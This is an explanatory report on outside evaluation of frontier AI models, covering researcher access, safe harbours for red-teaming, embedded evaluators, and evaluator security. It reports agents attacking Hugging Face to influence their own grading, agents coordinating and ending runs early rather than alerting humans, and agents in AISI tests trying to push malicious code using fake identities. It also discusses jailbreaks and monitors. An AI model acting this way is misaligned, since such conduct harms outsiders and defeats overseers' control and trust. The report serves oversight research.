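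### Research without a launch date

Some researchers want to study models for months, on questions unrelated to a release. METR can do this partly because several developers let it use their models for free, which creates a possible conflict of interest. Developers also run programmes for academics and other outside researchers. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered successful applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, which is enough for a small study but not for one on METR's scale. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have used about 12 billion tokens, which would cost $12,000 even at $1 per million. Credits alone also do not give researchers access to an unreleased model or permission to attack the safeguards.

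Researchers don't need the company's help if a model's weights are public, as with the DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR tested. For a closed model, an ordinary account is enough to answer some questions, such as whether a chatbot admits to being an AI when asked. In June 2026, the UK AISI published a test of this that covers text and speech in five languages.

But anyone who opens an account must accept the company's terms of service, which can prohibit the research itself. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, which is what a safeguard tester tries to do. The company can close the account halfway through a study, leaving the researcher unable to finish it or check the results. Researchers may also fear a lawsuit for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorised access to computers. Even if companies rarely sue, a university's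 lawyers may advise against the risk.

### The safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two commitments to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The company would not sue them (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). One co-author, the film artist Reid Southen, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney after investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images.

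Researchers need both commitments, because with only the legal one they could not be sued but might still lose the account they need for their work. The legal commitment is also easier for a company to make, because it can decide afterwards whether someone followed the rules. With a ban, the company has to act before it knows why a user is asking about nerve agents, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher.

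Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, so that companies would not choose their own critics. They also wanted companies to explain suspensions and let researchers appeal. An appeal would help a researcher if an automated system closed their account by mistake, though it might take too long to save a study with a deadline. Neither commitment would bind public prosecutors, so researchers would still face some legal risk.

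In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues called for standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect those who report them, and a way to pass reports to every company affected. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on a competitor's. Many businesses also build products on models they did not train, and they may never hear about a flaw reported only to the developer.

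Disclosure of flaws in AI safeguards follows the model of software security, where researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish. This process fits AI imperfectly. The same prompt can produce different replies, so a report has to include how often an attack works. A developer may also be unable to remove the weakness completely, which makes it harder to decide when publication is safe. In September 2025, the UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far software security methods apply to AI safeguards.

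Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic uses public bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. It says these bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler problems. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but testers had to apply and sign an NDA. Such programmes protect only the people a company admits, and only on the subjects it chooses.

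Anthropic has also proposed a severity scale, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, for jailbreaks related to hacking. SecurityBrief UK reports that the score depends on four measures, including how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. Anthropic said that no common standard existed, although jailbreaks range from trivial to very dangerous.

The lack of a standard had already mattered in June 2026. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, a disagreement over a perceived jailbreak was part of the justification for the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government imposed three days after Fable 5's launch. If one disputed flaw can help take a model off the market, developers have a stronger reason to discourage uninvited testing. An agreed scale would at least give companies and governments a common basis for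 discussing a flaw.

### Models released only to selected users

A safe harbour protects people who can already use a model, so it would not help researchers study one that the developer offers only to selected users. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, but only selected US organisations can use Mythos, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mythos can handle sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that criminals could misuse.

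Researchers cannot rely on the public version instead. When the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 detect a hacking request, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. An outsider who ran those tests on Fable 5 would learn almost nothing about Mythos 5, which scores far higher.

OpenAI restricts certain uses of its models more than it restricts access to the models themselves. Security professionals can verify their identity and apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some safeguards for defensive work. A similar programme for biology accepts only vetted organisations. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests. Both programmes are for people who want to use a model in their work, such as a bank's security team looking for flaws in its own software. They do not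 clearly cover an academic who wants to find out whether the model deceives its users or whether the company's safety claims are true.

The developer usually decides who gets access. RUSI reports that some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had or how freely they could test. That makes their results hard to interpret, because a model's failure at a task might be due to a lack of ability or to a hidden filter.

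Under Executive Order 14409, the US government now also helps choose the trusted partners that receive the most capable hacking models early. The government's June directive covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A rule like that could give two doctoral students in the same American laboratory different rights to study a model. The limits on Mythos 5.1 also shut out the UK AISI. eWeek points out that when an institute tests a model only after launch, it is too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anyone uses them.

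Developers have good reasons to limit access to a model that can break into well-defended systems. Vetting makes misuse less likely, and a developer can supervise 50 research groups more closely than 50,000. RUSI accepts the case for different levels of access but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused. It recommends a shared definition of each level, and access that is time-limited and no broader than the work requires.

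Published criteria would reveal little to an attacker and would let a rejected researcher see whether the decision was fair. But they would not stop a developer from favouring researchers likely to be friendly, or a government from favouring its own citizens. The independent vetting that Longpre and colleagues proposed for ordinary accounts could help here too. A university consortium, for instance, could judge applicants' competence and the value of their research, while the developer set the security conditions. Developers would have to give up their veto over who studies their most dangerous models, and none has yet offered to.

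## Evaluators working inside the company

Some evaluators now work in a developer's offices, on its computers, with permission to question its staff. They can read incident logs, see what employees use the model for, and ask engineers why a training run went wrong. An evaluator with an API account can only see how the model handles the tasks they give it.

Working inside the company helps most with problems the evaluator did not know to ask about. METR's assurance checklist works only if METR has guessed which facts could matter, but an evaluator reading internal documents may find a fault the checklist doesn't cover. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can also follow the decisions behind a model's training and release, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents.

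The company still controls the building, the user accounts and usually the length of the visit. It may be able to see which files an evaluator opens, and employees may be guarded around someone who will publish a report. How much an evaluator learns therefore depends on the terms of the visit, and OpenAI and Anthropic set very different terms in 2026.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking ability. It then allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that no law required OpenAI to make this much public. The three investigators published a 91-page report on 26 August.

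The evaluators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI. The first data they received had gaps that affected early versions of the report, so OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments. They spent six days on the investigation in total, spread over July and August.

Even then, the investigators could examine only what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, although the activity began earlier and continued later. OpenAI reported that between 13 and 19 July agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a large group of linked computers. The investigation did not cover what they did with that access. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the public evidence was consistent with agents having copied their weights out of the company or kept running secretly inside it, though he doubted that they had. With logs from the following week, the investigators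 might have been able to settle the question.

Critics also objected that OpenAI had limited the investigators to seven questions, which did not include whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. On 28 July, METR published an outline of the questions it thought outside researchers should answer after an incident like this and the access they might need.

OpenAI's terms prevented the three evaluators from following leads past 13 July. They would have had to narrow their subject anyway, because they had only six days and a single week of activity produced thousands of pages of transcripts. But they could have started with that week and kept the right to follow a lead into the next one.

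### The model they could not query

Most of the activity came from HPIM, an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

Keeping such a model offline is a sensible precaution, but it made the cause of the attack harder to find. The agents were working on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The investigators estimated that the intended flaw was impossible to exploit in roughly 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. An agent with an impossible task can pass only by breaking the rules, so these tasks may have encouraged the misbehaviour. With HPIM, the investigators could have rerun the test with only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still attacked anyone, which they cannot learn from logs of the original runs.

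The investigators also had far more text than three people could read, so they used AI to search and summarise it, at a cost to OpenAI of about $400,000 at public prices. That is about 400 times the credit that OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered an academic. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although it had played a minor part in the incident. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they could not rule it out and were not confident that they would have noticed.

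A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents under investigation. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its internal records to a competitor's servers, but investigators could run a model with public weights on OpenAI's own computers. That model would be weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but perhaps good enough to check a sample of Sol's summaries.

### What the investigation established

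Despite these limits, the investigators found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn more about the automated scorer, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. This corrected the public account that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. The agents had already worked out how to get the answer to any question.

If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have prevented much of the problem by protecting the answer key better. But agents that want to influence their own grading might cause trouble in many other tests, including ones without an answer key.

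The investigators also found that more agents had taken part than outsiders had known, and that some had ended their own runs early to help the group. A search of the transcripts turned up between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did. An evaluator could not have learned this by testing a released model, because the evidence was in the reasoning these agents wrote that week.

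Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that would begin with the AI company itself. This personal judgement depends on how fast Cotra expects models to improve. Other researchers can dispute it because the investigators were able to publish so much detail.

### Criticism in Congress

Two weeks after the report came out, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the limits on the investigation (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). In the letter, dated 9 September, he cited The New York Times for the claim that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The posts continued for weeks, and the researchers suggested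 that OpenAI had known about them by June.

Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had limited the dates, whether it had refused anything the investigators requested, and whether they had received data about the German website. The senator set a deadline of 24 September, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The company had already pointed out that HPIM was off limits to its own researchers too and that it had twice extended the visit. This answers part of the complaint but does not explain why the investigators had to stop at 13 July.

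The letter calls the investigation an "independent audit", which suggests more independence than the investigators had, since OpenAI decided what evidence they saw. Blumenthal used the episode to argue for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would make independent audits mandatory.

The senator also raised the problem of models becoming harder to monitor. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Safety researchers warned that changes in how Astra reasons could make a similar investigation harder in future. Better terms would not solve this problem, because permission to read a company's logs is much less useful if the models no longer write their reasoning in a form people can follow.

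### Anthropic's employee-like access

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement and committed Anthropic to giving a team such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants outsiders to study this material privately and publish their conclusions about the risks.

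Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their "employee-like" access to internal tools was similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. A company may keep some of its research from its own risk team, and METR would presumably not see that research either.

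Brinsa reports that Anthropic could also decline individual requests. METR still received more than it had expected. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it relied on the company's test scores for them. In that respect, the six evaluators had less access than METR gets in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, when it can run its own tasks.

One of the subjects METR planned to examine was how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic withdrew that subject partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders could have used the answer to judge whether the company's use of computing power matches its public concern about safety. METR disclosed the change, so readers at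 least know that nobody has checked how the computing power is divided.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions within categories that the two sides set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls within one. This gives Anthropic a good deal of control over the evidence. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company would not be able to veto what the evaluators publish, which is true of their conclusions.

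These terms did not apply to all of METR's work on Anthropic that month. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August risk report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR published the review on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues had started it before the new arrangement and expected different terms in future.

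### When the stay began

Published accounts give different starting dates for evaluators' work inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, and Brinsa gives the same dates for METR's access to internal data. But Amodei's essay, written a month after that starting date, presented embedded evaluators as a new commitment, and Anthropic announced only on 15 October that it had "started" to give employee-like access.

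METR most likely began in August with data and interviews, and got the equipment, internal tools and new publication terms later. Its approach to transparency for the assessment dates from 14 October, one day before Anthropic's announcement. If the tools also arrived around then, METR had full employee-like access for only about the last two weeks of its assessment. Amodei promised ongoing access, so 29 October may mark only the end of this piece of work.

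Six people had access, but the work on the assessment added up to about two and a half full-time staff, or about 138 working days over eleven five-day weeks. The three investigators at OpenAI had a combined 18 working days if they all worked all six days.

### SecureBio, Accenture and other evaluators

In its October announcement, Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It said that METR, which works on AI agents, had begun to receive employee-like access, but did not say the same of SecureBio or Accenture.

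Accenture's role is larger and more commercial. Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit of its kind.

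The money could help with the shortage of evaluators, but it also raises a question about independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture makes part of its money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. How well it meets Anthropic's standard will depend on who pays for each evaluation and what other business the two companies do together.

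Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said at a conference on the day of the announcement that access alone does not make an evaluation credible. Evaluators need expertise in the system they are assessing, and inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. EconoTimes reports that Solaiman also thought evaluators might need a model's weights to reproduce a test. A team inside the company can avoid some of these problems by asking the people who ran the original test, but another team would still need similar access to confirm the result.

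### Measuring the pace of research at Anthropic

METR published its main results from the stay on 5 November. It wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the increase was due to AI. If models greatly sped up the development of their successors, a company could move from a manageable model to a dangerous one before anyone outside had time to react.

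METR's staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. One of the most useful facts was the date when most employees could start using each model, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. An outsider who tracks progress by public launches can be months behind and never sees models that a company decides not to sell.

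The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The table gives this and the other main estimates.

| What METR estimated | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
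| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods |
| The same comparison with models from all developers in the analysis | 1.4 times | METR offers two explanations for the lower figure |
| Share of the current acceleration that is due to AI | About 80 percent | A subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty |

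The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. When METR changed its assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 might mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

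METR therefore also relied on other evidence, and its staff did not all agree. Scores from newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. But Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower finding concerns tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results, and METR was uncertain how far the gains carry over to other work.

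### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. By October 2026, METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on how much of it was due to AI.

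METR's estimate of 80 percent can be compared with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Suppose the current pace is r times the old one and the different causes simply add up. AI alone would then have raised the pace to:

1 + 0.8 × (r − 1)

The result is 1.8 if r is 2 and 2.6 if r is 3. It passes 2, a doubling, once r is above 2.25, which is well within the range METR considered plausible. METR's central estimate therefore fits Anthropic's statement, but its data cannot rule out that AI had more than doubled the pace by October.

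Employees felt a much larger effect. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even an accurate answer would be compatible with a much smaller effect on the company. If 55 percent of the time needed to improve a model went on work that AI made 12 times faster, and the other 45 percent went on waiting for training runs, the whole process would take half as long:

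0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.5

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers reported "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

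Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included:

- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much more a company gets from the same computing power
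- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

Readers would need this material to check METR's central judgement, because the public benchmark analysis allows any figure from 1.1 to 2.9 and other evidence helped METR settle on one near 2. The bottlenecks affect how much more a better AI model could speed up research. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power, it may add little more speed, but if they are short of good ideas, it could add a lot.

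Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on more capable models, defended the redactions on X. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched their own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a strong reason to withhold a training method but a weaker one to withhold every overall measure of progress, although competitors can also use such a measure to judge how much they would gain from copying an approach. Without seeing the material, outsiders cannot tell how much of it could have been published safely.

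METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Publishing everything would therefore not have settled the matter, but there is more to gain from letting other experts see evidence when it is ambiguous.

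Cotra (2026) had made a similar argument six weeks earlier, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra warned against rushing to have outsiders "verify" or "audit" companies' safety claims while the science of measuring loss of control is so young. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for testing whether a powerful model would try to escape control. If outsiders have to trust an evaluator's private judgement, the field cannot easily develop better standards.

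A partial remedy would be to let a second evaluator inside the company read the same evidence and publish its own conclusion. Anthropic already plans to work with several evaluators, so few additional people would learn its secrets. Readers still would not see the evidence, but they would learn whether two independent teams had drawn the same conclusion from it.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. The four include METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

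Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and the investigations they plan, but argued that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. The accord sets no minimum level of access, so OpenAI can plausibly say it has complied. Mowshowitz hoped the company would treat this phase as a step towards fuller access.

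### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. A supervisor who is there all year sees how the bank takes risks on ordinary days, as well as what it prepares for an inspection. An AI evaluator could also benefit from staying on site. For example, after METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. An evaluator still working inside the company could test the patches.

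The comparison fails because METR lacks the authority of bank supervisors. Bank supervisors work for a government, and the law gives them the right to see a bank's records and the means to make it correct dangerous practices. A bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company.

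Publicity can also restrain a company. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic had not publicly reached that conclusion, and it could not veto the finding. But publicity works only as long as ending the arrangement would embarrass the company more than accepting the results. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

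Bank supervisors also have firmer standards. A bank must hold a certain amount of capital, and a supervisor can calculate whether it does. Anthropic concedes that AI has no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay the evaluators. An evaluator may therefore find something worrying but be unable to point to a rule the company has broken.

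METR publishes its conclusions, while bank supervisors usually keep their findings about a particular bank confidential. Confidentiality does less harm in banking because a supervisor can act on a finding without telling anyone else. METR can only persuade, so each redaction reduces its already limited power.

Both kinds of evaluator may also hope to work for the institution they are assessing. During the assessment at Anthropic, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such conflicts will probably come up again, since AI developers and evaluators compete for the same small group of experts.

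A government could supply the authority that METR lacks. The European Commission already has that authority when there are grounds to open an evaluation, and Amodei's legislative plan of November would require companies to accept evaluators on their premises. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish ideas for government support by 15 December 2026, covering who pays embedded evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent. For the comparison with banking to be accurate, such a law would have to let evaluators stay against the company's wishes and give someone other than the company the final decision on redactions.

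## Protecting models and secrets while outsiders test them

Each outsider who gets access to a model, whether through an API key or by working in the developer's office, gives thieves another possible way in. Developers often cite this risk when they limit what evaluators can see. But the best-documented incidents of 2026 involving evaluators began with misused logins, exposed software or badly contained tests, and none required deep access to a model.

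### What a developer could lose

A stolen copy of the weights would usually be the worst loss. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model to imitate a very large number of its answers. This is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary API.

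Evaluators may also know trade secrets, such as how the developer trained the model, and launch dates that a competitor could use to time its own release. Some hold keys that a criminal could use to access versions of the model without safeguards, with no jailbreak required.

In April 2026, members of a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used this person's credentials and located the model with the help of data from a breach at another company. It reportedly avoided giving the model hacking tasks so that nobody would notice. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. Monitoring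 for unusual use might have helped, but stronger passwords would have done little to stop an insider who already had a valid login.

### RUSI's access and risk matrix

RUSI, a British think tank, ran three workshops on these risks in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and elsewhere. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google funded, rates eight kinds of access against seven security risks and one possible outcome, the use of a model to cause real harm.

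"High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means it contributes only a little. A dash means the risk does not apply.

| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding the model | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Harmful use | Accidental leaks | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the test |
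|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
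| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and networks | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"Rebuilding" means learning enough about how a developer made its model to build a similar one. "Tampering" means altering the model, for instance by planting a backdoor.

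Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk. They rank sending prompts and reading replies among the least risky kinds of access overall, but still rate the risk of jailbreaks as "high" and, because of distillation, the risk of theft as "medium".

The ratings describe how much each kind of access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Jailbreaks and theft of weights can both score "high", even though a jailbreak normally affects one session and a thief can keep the weights for good. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them. One rating looks doubtful because they mark stolen credentials as not applicable to connected tools and networks, but elsewhere in the paper they list it as a risk of that access, which can include API keys.

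### Protections for each risk

The paper also pairs risks with protections. The main ones are:

| Risk | Technical protections | Procedures and contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves; systems that block the export of files | Staff screening, session logs, a duty to destroy data |
| Rebuilding the model | An API limited to the agreed test | Approval based on need to know; a ban on collecting replies for distillation |
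| Jailbreaks | Fine-tuning only inside a sandbox | Time-limited red-teaming; agreed rules for disclosure |
| Harmful use | Levels of access that depend on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting; a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities |
| Accidental leaks | Software that stops sensitive data from leaving | Training; a duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Multifactor login, hardware keys, minimal permissions | Monitoring for unusual use; a security assessment before access begins |
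| Access that outlasts the test | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular reviews of who has access; end dates in contracts |

The paper's list of protections has no separate entry for tampering, although tampering is one of the main reasons that letting evaluators change a model is high-risk. Sandboxed fine-tuning would partly protect against it.

Hurel and colleagues have developers and evaluators share responsibility for the contracts and most of the procedures, including policies for how evaluators store, send and keep transcripts. But they make developers alone responsible for the technical protections, although a thief could also steal a key from an evaluator's computer.

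### How METR keeps secrets

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted to a single project team. It labels documents and chat channels with their level so staff do not have to remember it. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even among colleagues who know which model it is. They call its developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers testing the model can run it or read its replies, and they work on a secret copy of METR's testing software.

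These rules are meant to stop small slips from giving away a developer's plans. METR warns its staff about meeting titles on the screens outside meeting rooms, conversations that carry through walls, and forecasts on public prediction markets. Even a truthful statement that METR has no access to one model can be revealing if staff then decline to answer the same question about another. New employees practise with mock questioning, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

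Small teams limit how much one careless or dishonest employee can reveal, but they also leave fewer colleagues able to check a result before METR sends it to the developer.

By February 2026 METR had a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls as of a single date. The following month, someone stole one of METR's API keys.

### A stolen key and a search for weaknesses

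METR (2026) describes how an attacker stole an API key and used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models over three weeks. A researcher with no access to sensitive models was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. A flaw in the app's AI-written code silently disabled the login, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the system and got the key by asking one of the agents for it.

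METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and often produce strange errors. The developer had given it free credits, so there was no budget to run out, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. Free access therefore left METR without a warning that a paying customer would normally have.

In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their logins. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool that could search its unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to hold only data on non-sensitive models, but it also held some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had probed the tool too, but METR found no sign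 that they had discovered the flaw or seen any private data.

Limiting what each key could access reduced the damage in March, because the researcher's key worked only for public models. In May, that separation had already failed because sensitive material was in the wrong database, and METR was partly lucky. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems, and added spending alerts where it can. Staff must also pass a security review before putting an application online.

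### Responsibility for containing a test

In the UK AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, the security incidents came from the agents being tested, not from an intruder. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

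The agents used an internet connection that the institute had given them to download tools, and did not break out of their sandbox. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, with permission. When a developer allows this, third parties depend mainly on the tester's controls for protection.

AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, though this does not explain every case. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI was not monitoring the tests as they ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring, on 28 July. Staff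 then stopped the tests within about an hour.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its testing after making three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- tighter limits on what agents can reach online
- monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test
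- a review of how it designs tests, including checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way

An agent tested under these limits may look weaker than it is, because a real attacker can use the whole internet. The pause also meant that for about two months the institute could not run the tests most relevant to a dangerous new model.

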